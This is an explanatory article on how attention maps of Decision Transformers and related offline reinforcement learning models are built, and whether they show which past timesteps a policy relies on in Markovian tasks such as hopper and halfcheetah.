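# Attention maps as a test of which past steps a sequence model relies on

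## Transformer policies and how an attention map is made

A transformer is a neural network that represents each item of a sequence as a vector, called a token, and passes information between tokens through an operation called attention. For each pair of tokens, attention produces a weight between 0 and 1, which is the share of its attention that one token gives to the other. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Researchers have since also used it for policies, the rules by which an agent such as a robot or a game player chooses its next action.

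A transformer policy works from a stretch of recent history, not just the present situation. It is hard to tell from outside which parts of that history the policy relies on, so people plot its attention weights as a grid, called an attention map. Vaswani and colleagues already mentioned this kind of inspection as a side benefit of their design. To read an attention map, one needs to know what went into the model, how it computed the weights, and how the person who made the figure processed them.

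### Learning from recordings

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The problem is usually formalized as a Markov decision process. At timestep $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, and a new state follows with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. A task is Markovian when the current state and action fix the distribution of what comes next, so that earlier steps add no information about it. The agent aims to learn a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

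In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories instead of by trying actions out itself. The trajectories come from another policy or mixture of policies, called the behaviour policy. This approach is useful for robots and cars, where trial and error is expensive, but the agent cannot check what would have happened after an action that nobody recorded.

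*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides the recordings that most offline methods have reported results on since. The tasks that matter most for attention maps use three simulated bodies that move in two dimensions.

Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, the policy observes eleven numbers: the height and angle of the torso, three joint angles, and six velocities. It outputs three torques, one per hinge. The reward at each timestep is 1 point for staying healthy, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends when the torso drops to a height of 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and otherwise after 1,000 steps. Because the observation includes velocities, a policy does not need to compare successive timesteps to determine how fast a joint is moving.

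The other two bodies are variations on this. Walker2d has a second leg, 17 observed numbers and six torques. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documentation, its torso can tilt further before it counts as fallen, up to 1 radian. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation describes Halfcheetah as a running body of nine parts, also with 17 observed numbers and six torques, whose reward grows with the distance it moves forward.

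For each body, D4RL offers several datasets that differ in the policy that collected the data. Four of them derive from soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns online by acting in the simulator. A fifth, named random, comes from an untrained policy. Fu and colleagues describe the datasets in the first three rows below, and DI-engine's *D4RL (MuJoCo)* documentation describes the expert set.

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | Samples |
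|---|---|---|
| medium | One policy whose training stopped early | 1 million per body |
| medium-replay | All the successive policies of a training run, up to the medium level | 200,920 (hopper), 101,000 (halfcheetah), 100,930 (walker2d) |
| medium-expert | Medium and expert policies in equal parts | 2 million per body |
| expert | One policy trained to expert level | 1 million per body |

The medium-replay data are the contents of the replay buffer, where the learning algorithm stores everything it has experienced so far, including its clumsy early attempts. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) puts the medium policy's score at about a third of an expert's. The sample counts are from the 2020 paper. A later release, v2, corrected hopper's performance and the position and velocity fields, according to the Farama Foundation's *D4RL* notes, so the training data differ slightly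 between papers that used different releases.

D4RL reports results on a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

Uniformly random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100, though a model can score above 100. Chen and colleagues trained a model that scored 67.6 on hopper-medium and 107.6 on hopper-medium-expert.

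These labels can mean something different outside D4RL. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, point out that D4RL is still the default benchmark although its datasets depend on simulator versions that nobody maintains any more. They recorded new data for the same bodies with stronger experts, whose return on walker2d is 1.49 times that of D4RL's reference expert. Plain imitation of the recorded actions scores 94.5 (at the best checkpoint) on their medium data for hopper, while Chen and colleagues got 63.9 with plain imitation on D4RL's hopper-medium.

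### The Decision Transformer

Chen and colleagues treated offline reinforcement learning as a problem of continuing a sequence, much as a language model continues a text. Their model, the Decision Transformer (DT), takes in three kinds of token per timestep, always in the same order:

$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \; \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \; \dots$$

Here $\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$ is the return-to-go (RTG), the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode. For recorded episodes, it can be computed from the rewards. At run time, the user chooses a target return, and after every step the program subtracts the reward just received. For hopper, Chen and colleagues set the target to 3,600, so if the first step earns 3, the second RTG is 3,597. The idea is that a model trained on good and bad trajectories, each labelled with its outcome, will produce good actions when given a high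 target return.

The model receives only the last $K$ timesteps, where $K$ is the context length. $K$ was 20 for all three bodies. With the Farama Foundation's default settings, a hopper timestep lasts 0.008 seconds, so the whole history spans 0.16 seconds of movement. Attention to the "distant" past in a hopper map therefore reaches back no further than that.

The RTG, state and action each pass through their own linear layer, which turns them into vectors of equal length. To each of these the model adds a learned vector that marks the timestep and is the same for all three tokens of a step. The tokens then pass through a stack of attention layers, and the model predicts the action from the output at the latest state token, $s_t$. It doesn't use the output at the action token that follows, because during training that token contains the action to be predicted. When the model chooses an action,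 its input therefore has $3K-1$ tokens rather than $3K$. With $K=20$, that is 59 tokens, the last of which is the current state.

In training, the model predicts an action from every state token in the window, and the loss averages the errors. The context for these predictions grows from one timestep at the first state to twenty at the last. For continuous actions such as torques, the error is the squared difference from the recorded action. Chen and colleagues found no gain from also predicting states or RTGs, so the standard version predicts only actions, and only from the state tokens.

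### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer contains one or more heads, each of which performs the same calculation with its own learned matrices. Call the incoming tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The head multiplies each by three matrices and gets three vectors per token, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \quad k_i = x_i W^K, \quad v_i = x_i W^V$$

The head uses queries and keys only to compare tokens, and values to pass information between them. To find how much token $i$ takes from token $j$, the head computes the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ and divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The head then applies a softmax. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large (for random components with variance 1, the variance of the dot product is $d_k$), and large inputs push the softmax into a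 region where learning nearly stops.

Before the softmax comes the causal mask. This is the rule that no token may draw on a later one, and Vaswani and colleagues imposed it by setting the forbidden entries to minus infinity. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) presents the same thing as a matrix $M$ added to the scaled dot products, with 0 where attention is allowed and $-\infty$ where it is not. The softmax then exponentiates each entry and divides by the row's total. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so the forbidden weights vanish and the others add up to 1:

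$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_k})} \;\; \text{for } j \le i, \qquad w_{ij} = 0 \;\; \text{for } j > i$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $z_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$. In matrix form, the head computes $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k} + M)\,V$.

A small example makes this concrete. Take three tokens, a state $s_1$, an action $a_1$ and the next state $s_2$, with the RTGs left out to keep the table short. Suppose the three matrices have produced these vectors:

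| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| $s_2$ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1, 1) |

The keys have four components, so the divisor is 2. The model would read the next action from the token $s_2$. The dot products for $s_2$ with the three keys are 0, 2 and 4, which become 0, 1 and 2 after scaling. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

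For $a_1$ the scaled dot products are 1, 0 and 2. Without a mask, this token would give two thirds of its weight to $s_2$, which lies in its future. The mask removes that entry and the softmax shares everything out between the remaining two, 0.73 and 0.27. The first token has only itself to attend to, and its weight is 1 whatever its query and key happen to be. The complete attention map is:

| Attending token | to $s_1$ | to $a_1$ | to $s_2$ |
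|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| $s_2$ | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The output for $s_2$ is $0.09 \times (4,0) + 0.24 \times (0,2) + 0.67 \times (1,1)$, or about (1.03, 1.15). Two more operations follow. The head's output goes through another learned matrix, the output projection $W^O$, which brings it back to the length of a token; where a layer has several heads, it first joins their outputs end to end. Say the tokens have three components and the projection yields (1.03, 1.15, 1.03). Then comes the residual connection: the layer adds the token's own incoming vector to the result. If $x_3$ was (2, −1, 0), what leaves the attention layer is (3.03, 0.15, 1.03). A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, with a residual connection of its own, and the next layer starts over. (The example leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales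 the vectors along the way.)

The map shows only the weights from this calculation, not the values, the projection or the vector that travels along the residual connection.

Papers use "score" for two different quantities. In *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024), it is the dot product of query and key, before the softmax. *Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses "attention score" for the weight that comes out of the softmax, as does *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) when describing its maps. A scaled dot product can be any number, including a negative one, and has meaning only relative to the others in its row. In the example, 2 was the largest entry in all three rows, but it became 0.67 in the last row and 0 in the other two, where it was masked. From here on, "attention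 weight" means the share after the softmax, and "scaled dot product" means the quantity before it.

### From the weights to the picture

Each head produces one grid per input. The models that Chen and colleagues trained on the three bodies have three layers with a single head each, so every input produces three grids. Their models for Atari video games have six layers of eight heads, so every input produces 48. The matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are fixed after training, but the tokens change at every timestep, so the grids change too. A full hopper episode produces 3,000 grids, and a figure has room for perhaps four, so researchers have to select or average them.

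Kim and colleagues chose the first layer of a DT trained on hopper-medium. Their map is a grid of 59 rows and 59 columns. Number 1 is the oldest RTG, 2 the oldest state, 3 the oldest action, 4 the next RTG, and so on up to 59, the current state. Three neighbouring columns make up one timestep. The RTG columns are paler than the rest, which produces regular vertical stripes. Adding up the three columns of each timestep would also have given a correct map, but it would have removed the stripes, and with them any sign that the head treats RTGs differently from states and actions.

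What a column represents depends on the layer. In the first layer, the token in column 20 contains only one state and its timestep marker. By the second layer, it has taken in information from the tokens before it, so a weight on it may also bring in information from earlier timesteps. The layer also determines which rows matter. The model reads its action off the last state token, so in the final layer only the bottom row of the map affects the decision. The other 58 rows could change completely without altering the action, and those for RTGs and actions aren't used for any prediction even during training. A reader sees the whole grid at once, though the bottom row takes up less than 2 per cent of its height. In the lower layers, earlier rows do matter, because their outputs feed into the next layer.

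Averaging over heads can produce a pattern that no head has. Suppose a second head in the example above had attention weights from $s_2$ to the three tokens of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the mirror image of the first head's. The mean weights are 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38. One head favours the newest token and the other the oldest, but the averaged map shows attention spread fairly evenly.

Published maps also combine inputs in different ways. In Key-to-Door, a grid world, the agent must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door in the last. Chen and colleagues overlaid the attention weights from every timestep of one successful episode. The resulting map shows which timesteps receive large weights at some point in the episode, but makes it hard to see when they receive them.

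Wang and colleagues instead averaged over the first 1,000 steps at which the trained policy chose an action, on hopper and on halfcheetah. They compared a DT with their own variant, which keeps the RTGs out of the token sequence. With 30 timesteps, the axes of the DT's map cover 90 tokens and those of the variant's cover 60. The last of these is $a_{30}$, which is odd because the model has yet to choose that action. Each row adds up to 1 in both maps, but the weight on a timestep is split among three cells in the DT's map and two in the variant's, so the same colour can represent different total attention to a timestep. Wang and colleagues do not name the layer or head they used for the maps, or say whether they averaged over several.

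Averaging over timesteps also hides attention whose position changes from one timestep to the next. Suppose a head in a hopper policy always puts 0.9 of its weight on the step when the foot last touched the ground. Each map would have one bright cell in its bottom row. But the last touchdown may be anywhere from 1 to 18 steps back, and if all those distances are equally common, the averaged map shows a weight of 0.05 on each of the 18 steps. A head that always spread the same 0.9 evenly over those steps, regardless of when the foot touched down, would produce the same average.

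## How attention maps have been read as evidence of temporal reliance

In 2021, two groups published attention maps of transformers trained on recorded trajectories, and both took the maps as evidence of what the model had learned. Since 2023, researchers have more often used maps to diagnose a fault in the Decision Transformer and to justify changing or replacing its attention layers.

### The maps of 2021

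*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer at about the same time as Chen and colleagues introduced the DT. It differs from the DT in two ways that affect its maps. It gives each number in a state or action its own token, so one hopper timestep takes up 15 tokens: eleven for the state, three for the torques and one for the reward. It also predicts all of these tokens, whereas the DT predicts only the actions. To act, the program has the model generate many continuations of the trajectory and picks the one with the highest predicted return.

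Janner and colleagues' model has four layers of four heads. They showed attention maps for one head from the first layer and one from the third, recorded while the model predicted a hopper trajectory, and omitted the rewards. In one map, the head attends mostly to the previous timestep when the model predicts states and actions, which Janner and colleagues described as the pattern of a model that has learned the Markov property. The other map is striped because, for each number in the state, the head attends mostly to the same number at several earlier timesteps. When the model predicts the torso's angle, for example, this head attends mostly to a run of earlier torso angles. For actions, it attends more to past actions than to past states.

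The pattern in the actions surprised Janner and colleagues, because plain imitation usually treats an action as a function of states alone. They compared the pattern to action smoothing, a technique that some planning algorithms use to keep successive actions from changing abruptly.

The Markov label fits the state predictions best, because the Markov property concerns what determines the next state, which this model predicts. But one head out of 16 can't show that the whole model relies on a single past step, and the striped head is evidence against this, if attention weights are evidence at all. Janner and colleagues also tested the idea more directly by training a version that could attend to only one past timestep. On a simulated humanoid whose full state was visible, it predicted about as well as the original.

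Chen and colleagues mapped attention on Key-to-Door, a task in which the distant past plainly matters because the reward at the door depends on the key from the first room. The context covered the entire episode, and the training data were random walks. For this experiment, Chen and colleagues modified the DT to predict the return as well as the action, so that they could track its estimate of success during an episode.

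The estimate changed as relevant events happened, and the attention weights were large near two of them: picking up the key and reaching the door. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model had formed associations between states and rewards that enabled it to predict the return accurately. The map matches what one would expect from the rules of the task, but it covers a single successful episode, so it doesn't show where the weights are large when the agent misses the key.

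An early version of the later complaint about scattered attention also appeared in 2021. *StARformer*, which presents a transformer for control from images, argues that learning Markov-like dependencies from scratch is hard and may waste computation, since the other dependencies may be weaker. It proposes interleaving two transformers, one for single transitions and one for the long sequence.

### Decision ConvFormer's case against the filled triangle

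Kim and colleagues used an attention map to question whether attention, which came from language processing, suits data from a Markov decision process. In their first-layer map of a Decision Transformer on hopper-medium, weight is spread across the whole lower triangle, though the return-to-go columns are paler. The bottom row, which belongs to the current state, has weight on all 20 timesteps. They took this to mean that the model treats the past 20 timesteps as equally important.

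They counter this with two facts about Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. First, once the previous state is known, older states add no information about the current one. Second, an ergodic chain (roughly, one that can get from any state to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle) approaches the same distribution over states wherever it starts.

Kim and colleagues judged the filled triangle inconsistent with both facts. They therefore replaced each weight computed from a query and a key with a directly learned number, one for each pair of positions. They kept the value matrix and retrained the model. With 59 tokens, 1,770 of the learned numbers lie on or below the diagonal. By comparison, the query and key matrices of a single head hold 32,768 numbers if tokens, queries and keys all have length 128.

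The trained matrix was almost banded, with large entries only near the diagonal. The model also scored far better than the standard DT. Kim and colleagues concluded that the filled triangle is an artefact of computing the weights from queries and keys, and that it does not capture the local associations in the data. In its basic form, their own model, Decision ConvFormer (DC), mixes tokens with convolution filters instead of attention layers. These filters are fixed weighted sums over neighbouring tokens. Each filter covers six tokens, enough for the current timestep and the previous one.

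This experiment is more informative than the map alone because it changes a model instead of only inspecting a trained one. But it changes several things at once, any of which could produce the band. The directly learned numbers are the same for every input, whereas an ordinary head's weights depend on the input. The learned numbers also appear not to pass through a softmax, so a row need not sum to 1, and an entry can shrink to zero without increasing the others.

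A fixed matrix also cannot represent a dependency whose distance varies, such as that of the imagined head that attends to the foot's last touchdown. It could at best approximate that head by spreading small weights over 18 timesteps. The band therefore shows which fixed distances are useful across the whole dataset, not what the original DT relied on.

Kim and colleagues also cited in support a 2023 finding by Lawson and Qureshi that a DT loses almost no performance when its attention parameters are swapped for those of a DT trained on a different simulated body. This finding fits poorly with the rest of their case, because if another robot's attention parameters do nearly as well, the exact weights may not matter much to the action, and a filled triangle would then be only a minor fault.

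An attention map also depends on how long the model has been trained, and a single published map shows only one point in training. *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the distribution of attention weights in a Decision Transformer and in a version built on the pretrained language model GPT-2, earlier and later in training on hopper-medium.

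### Readings since 2025

By 2025, researchers were using this diagnosis as a starting point for new designs. In *Long-Short Decision Transformer*, Wang, Karanasou and colleagues (2025) take the view that DTs capture long-range dependencies well but struggle with local relationships, especially the Markovian properties of many offline datasets, while Decision ConvFormer captures local patterns but struggles with tasks that need a long memory. Their model, LSDT, handles the two kinds of dependency in separate parallel branches, and they report consistent performance on both Markovian and non-Markovian datasets. Later work cites the paper for the finding that the DT's attention is scattered.

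*What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) draws a much more favorable conclusion from its attention maps. It concludes that long-term dependency generally exists in the transformer and does not suggest that this is a problem. A diffusion planner generates a whole stretch of trajectory together, starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The maps show attention in the planner's first layer, averaged over its heads, at different denoising steps. They cover nine datasets in which a robot works in a kitchen or an agent finds its way through a maze.

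The two judgments don't strictly contradict each other, because a planner lays out a route while a policy picks the next torque. But three of the nine datasets come from Maze2D, where the agent is a point mass and the state consists of its position and velocity, so the task is as Markovian as hopper. Whether long-range attention is judged a strength or a flaw evidently depends on more than the Markov property.

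Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree with the critics in *Less is More*. They analyzed the DT using entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread out, and attributed what they call attention "dispersal" to inconsistencies in the distributions of states, actions and rewards. They proposed a sequence model without attention.

#### Taking the returns out of the sequence

Wang, Liu and colleagues published the Decoupled Decision Transformer (DDT) in January 2026. Their argument starts with algebra rather than an attention map. Since neighbouring RTGs differ by exactly one reward, the older ones add only a record of past rewards. If the last three RTGs are 3,600, 3,597 and 3,594.5, the current target is 3,594.5 and the last two rewards were 3 and 2.5. The model needs the target, but Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that it has no use for the past rewards, because in the standard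 theory an agent that cannot see the full state infers it from observations and actions alone. DDT therefore uses only the latest RTG. After the attention layers, it applies adaptive layer normalisation (adaLN), which uses that RTG to rescale and shift the output vector from which the model predicts the action.

DDT scored about 10 per cent higher than the DT, and Wang, Liu and colleagues turned to attention maps to explain why. They reason that hopper and halfcheetah are Markovian, so in theory a policy needs only the most recent state, and the weights should ideally gather near the diagonal. By that standard the DT's maps, averaged over the first 1,000 steps, look scattered, and DDT's come closer to the ideal. They compared the maps by eye and did not calculate, for instance, what share of the weight falls on the last two timesteps in each model.

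The algebra is sound whether or not the agent sees the full state, but it only concerns old RTGs. The interpretation of the maps depends on a much stronger claim. If a hopper policy needs only the most recent state, then the 29 earlier states in the window and their actions are as redundant as the 29 earlier RTGs, yet DDT keeps all of those states and actions in its input.

#### Four variants on halfcheetah

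Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DT-JEPA*, published a similar comparison in October 2026. Their model does away with the RTG as the signal that guides the action. Instead, it predicts a compressed representation of the coming stretch of trajectory from the history, and uses that. The name comes from the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a method of training networks to predict representations of missing data, not the data themselves. Two choices, what the signal is and how it enters the model, give four variants:

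| Signal | Enters as a token | Enters through adaLN |
|---|---|---|
| Return-to-go | DT | RTG-AdaLN |
| Predicted future | JEPA-Token | DT-JEPA |

Ni and colleagues plotted attention weights for all four models on halfcheetah-medium-replay. The DT's map is the most diffuse. The weights are closer to the diagonal in RTG-AdaLN, closer still in JEPA-Token, and closest in DT-JEPA. Ni and colleagues consider this meaningful because halfcheetah has "a strong local Markov structure", meaning that nearby transitions mostly determine the current state and action, and distant tokens are generally less informative. They take the DT's diffuse map as a sign that it does not sharply separate useful tokens from less useful ones. They suggest that a prediction of the future helps the model pick out the recent steps that matter.

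Each of their models has four layers of four heads, so every input produces 16 attention maps. Neither the caption nor the discussion identifies the layer or head shown, or mentions averaging. This omission matters because two heads of the same model looked quite different in Janner and colleagues' figure.

The design does have an advantage over comparing two models, because it separates the signal from how it enters the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues made essentially the same change as going from the DT to RTG-AdaLN, and on halfcheetah both groups saw the map become more local. But JEPA-Token puts a guiding token back into the sequence, and its map is more local than RTG-AdaLN's. So a shorter or cleaner token sequence cannot be the only reason the weights move towards the diagonal.

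### The argument in six premises

The researchers who treat a scattered map as a fault rely on much the same argument, though they leave parts of it unstated. Written out in full, it runs:

1. The task is Markovian.
2. So only the most recent steps matter for choosing an action.
3. So the attention weights of a good model should lie near the diagonal.
4. Attention weights show which steps a model uses.
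5. So a scattered map reveals that the model relies on steps it should ignore.
6. Correcting this misplaced reliance explains why the modified model scores better.

Wang, Liu and colleagues assert premise 1 without qualification for hopper and halfcheetah. Kim and colleagues assume it for offline data in general, but concede that the Markov property can be weak in certain tasks and suggest adding an attention layer back into DC for those. Wang, Karanasou and colleagues claim it only for many datasets. Ni and colleagues refer to "strong" local structure, which is a looser idea than the Markov property the others use, since a task either has that property or lacks it.

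The papers use different versions of premise 2. Kim and colleagues claim that, given the previous state, older states add nothing about the next one, but the standard DT does not predict states. Wang, Liu and colleagues make the claim about actions. Their version is the strictest because, taken literally, it leaves no use for any timestep but the current one. They soften it in premise 3, where the ideal becomes a focus on adjacent timesteps. Ni and colleagues say only that nearby transitions matter most, which leaves room for some attention to older ones.

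The papers argue least for premise 4, that large weights show what a model uses. Kim and colleagues describe the weights as capturing how far each output depends on each input token. Wang, Liu and colleagues say a map can summarise how the model handles dependencies over time, and Ni and colleagues introduce theirs as a way to understand how the variants use historical information. The more favourable readings need this premise just as much. Without it, the scattered maps are not evidence of what a model uses, and neither are Janner and colleagues' Markovian head or the bright cells at the key in Key-to-Door.

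Kim and colleagues take the firmest position on premise 5, calling the Decision Transformer's attention module inappropriate for the local patterns in this kind of data. Ni and colleagues write only that the diffuse map suggests a failure to discriminate. Janner and colleagues found an attention head that drew on several past timesteps in the same task, hopper, but they likened it to action smoothing rather than treating it as a defect.

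Wang, Liu and colleagues present premise 6 as a hypothesis, writing that the improvement "may be related" to how DDT allocates its attention. Elsewhere in the paper they are less careful, and write that they infer a more efficient allocation from the maps. Kim and colleagues also attribute DC's scores to its grasp of local patterns, but they offer another explanation that doesn't depend on attention maps. DC has far fewer parameters than the DT, and they argue that its complexity is closer to what the task requires, so it overfits less. Ni and colleagues use their maps as evidence of how the two design choices work together, not to explain scores, and they test the effect on performance separately.

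## What a Markovian task predicts about attention

The first three premises lead from a Markovian task to a bright diagonal, but the meaning of "Markovian" changes between them, so they don't form a single deduction. The last step also fails, even on a dataset where the past really is useless.

### Three claims under one word

The Markov property is a claim about conditional independence: given some facts, other facts add nothing. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, call a sequence a Markov chain of order $m$ if the last $m$ symbols predict the next one as well as the entire past does. In a Markov decision process the order is 1, and the action counts too:

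$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Old states in a Markovian task can still be very informative on their own, but they are redundant once the current state is known. For example, in a chain of zeros and ones that switches with probability 0.01 at each step, if the symbol 20 steps ago was a 1, the current symbol is a 1 with probability 0.83. But anyone who can see the current symbol gains nothing from the old one when predicting the next.

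Researchers use the word for at least three claims:

| Claim | What it means | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian dynamics | The next state depends only on the current state and action | The environment |
| Memoryless optimum | Some optimal policy needs only the current state | The environment and its rewards |
| Memoryless data | The recorded action depends only on the current state | Whoever produced the recordings |

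If the dynamics are Markovian and the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is a memoryless optimal policy. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof. Other optimal policies can depend on the past. For example, if two actions are equally good in some state, a policy that alternates between them is also optimal.

Even when a task isn't Markovian, the best action may not depend on past steps. In one variant of the simulated-body tasks, the agent receives the sum of its rewards only when the episode ends. That sum depends on up to 1,000 steps, but the best action still depends only on the current state and the time left, because no action can change the rewards already accumulated.

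Neither claim establishes how the recorded actions were produced. Fu and colleagues collected D4RL's maze datasets with a controller that steers through a list of waypoints and keeps track of which ones it has reached. The maze has Markovian dynamics, but the agent can pass the same spot twice at the same velocity and turn left one time and right the other, because the controller was heading for different waypoints. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) names people and hand-engineered controllers as natural sources of such data.

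A Decision Transformer learns to reproduce recorded actions, so memoryless data is the claim that matters most for it. Hopper-medium satisfies it, since one fixed policy chose every action from the current state alone. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(a_t \mid \hat{R}_t, s_t, \text{history}) \propto \pi_B(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(\hat{R}_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi_B$ is the behaviour policy. The history doesn't appear on the right, because old steps can affect the remaining return only through the current state and action. A perfect predictor of the recorded actions would therefore need the current state, the current return-to-go and the timestep (with less time left, the same state leads to a lower return). The last two tokens contain all of this. Datasets that mix several behaviour policies don't fit the formula.

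### Decision ConvFormer's step from states to actions

Kim and colleagues' argument against the filled triangle relies on an independence property of state prediction, but a DT learns only to predict actions. Its attention could ignore the structure of the state transitions without making its action predictions worse, unless that structure also helped to predict actions.

They consider the local pattern crucial for identifying the transition and reward functions, which they call fundamental for decision-making. This is right for a planner that simulates the consequences of its actions, but a DT doesn't simulate anything. It maps a situation and a target return to the action that usually went with them in the recordings.

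The argument also depends on memoryless data, though Kim and colleagues don't mention it. They treat the sequence of states as a Markov chain, leaving out the actions. Since $s_{t+1}$ depends on $a_t$, this is valid only if $a_t$ depends on nothing older than $s_t$. In the maze recordings $a_t$ does depend on something older, because where the agent goes next depends on which waypoint the controller is tracking.

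Their other fact, that an ergodic chain's state stops depending on its past, holds in the long run, but how quickly this happens varies widely. In the chain that switches with probability 0.01, two thirds of the initial difference between starting at 0 and starting at 1 remains after 20 steps. With a switching probability of 0.25, about a millionth remains. A hopper's context covers 0.16 seconds, and the influence of a moving body's earlier state doesn't fade much in that time.

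Even so, old states are redundant on hopper-medium for the reason given above. Premise 2 therefore holds there, at least for a perfect predictor, but premise 3 still doesn't follow.

### What the last token already contains

The token for $s_t$, from which the model reads its action, starts out as the current state, and the residual connection carries that content past every attention layer. If $w_j$ are the weights in the bottom row of the map, the vector that leaves an attention layer at this position is

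$$y = x_{s_t} + \Big(\sum_j w_j v_j\Big) W^O$$

The first term contains the current state, and no attention weight multiplies it. The feed-forward networks can compute an action from that state. If the action depends only on the current state, the model can compute it with any attention weights, as long as the second term stays negligible.

In the earlier worked example, the last token's incoming vector was (2, −1, 0). If the output projection $W^O$ is zero, the layer outputs that same vector whether the attention weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, a third each, or all on the oldest token. One can build three models this way that choose the same action for every input, but whose attention maps show a bright diagonal, an evenly filled triangle and a bright left-hand column, respectively. The softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, but the task doesn't determine how they are distributed across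 the tokens.

Training can produce a model that makes almost no use of attention. Makkuva and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head on sequences of 1,024 binary symbols, in which a 0 was followed by a 1 with probability 0.2 and a 1 by a 0 with probability 0.3. They proved that a model can reach the lowest possible loss using only the residual connection and ignoring the past in the attention layer. In the trained models, the attention term was about 1 per cent of the size of the layer's output, averaged over five runs. The predictions matched the true probabilities whatever the earlier symbols had been.

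These models were tiny, with four-component tokens, so the result shows what training can do but doesn't establish what a DT does on hopper. The result wasn't reliable even in these models. With switching probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the same model often got stuck predicting the long-run average and ignored the current symbol as well.

There is some evidence from a real DT, from which Kim and colleagues removed the attention module. On halfcheetah, the average score on the medium and medium-replay data was 39.5 without attention, against 39.8 for the full model. They tried this after finding that a shorter context made almost no difference on halfcheetah, so it is a favourable case for removing attention. Without attention, no token can receive information from another, so unless they also changed the input, the model must have chosen its torques from the current state without access to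 the target return.

A Decision Transformer normally needs to get the target return from another token, and the current return-to-go is in the neighbouring column, 58 of 59. This is the only attention the task requires, but the task doesn't determine how large the weight must be, because a weight of 0.05 on a value vector of length 20 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on one of length 2.

On hopper, the model could also use an RTG from an earlier step. A return of 3,600 over 1,000 steps averages 3.6 per step, so the oldest of 20 RTGs is only about 68 points above the current one and would serve almost as well. The RTG columns hold the only information the last token lacks, yet they are the pale ones in Kim and colleagues' map, which counts slightly against the usual reading.

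DDT receives its RTG after the attention layers, so on hopper-medium its last token needs no information from any other token. Yet DDT's hopper map is closer to the diagonal than the DT's. This can't be because the task requires local attention.

A head has to put its attention weight somewhere, and weight on old tokens can add irrelevant information to the last token's vector. Training could plausibly reduce this by moving the weight to the current state, on the diagonal of the attention map, but it could also shrink the value vectors or the output projection. The loss is the same either way, so the outcome depends on the starting point and the optimiser rather than on the Markov property.

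A diagonal can also appear before a model has seen the task. *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* identifies three heads out of twelve in the language model GPT-2 that attend strongly to the last token, even when the vectors for states, actions and RTGs are random. In these heads, large positive numbers on the diagonal dominate the matrix product $W^Q (W^K)^T$. A token's dot product with itself is then roughly a weighted sum of squares, which is large, while its dot products with other random tokens average out near zero. Such a head would produce a bright diagonal whether its input came from hopper, a maze or random numbers.

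### When a neighbouring step is necessary

If the model has to predict the next state instead of the action, it needs both $s_t$ and $a_t$. When it makes this prediction at the token for $a_t$, it already has the action in its residual connection, but it has to attend to the previous token to get the state.

The Trajectory Transformer gives every number its own token, so it has to combine information from more tokens than a Decision Transformer (DT) does. To predict the next torso height, it needs the whole state and all the torques. So when Janner and colleagues saw a head attend to the previous timestep during state prediction, the pattern matched a requirement of the task that a DT on hopper doesn't have.

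A policy also needs an adjacent timestep when part of the state is hidden. Ni and colleagues tested policies on simulated bodies whose velocities were hidden, and pointed out that two successive positions are enough to infer them. It is therefore reasonable to expect attention weight just off the diagonal in these tasks. The critics' ideal, a focus on adjacent timesteps, fits a hopper with hidden velocities better than the hopper they used.

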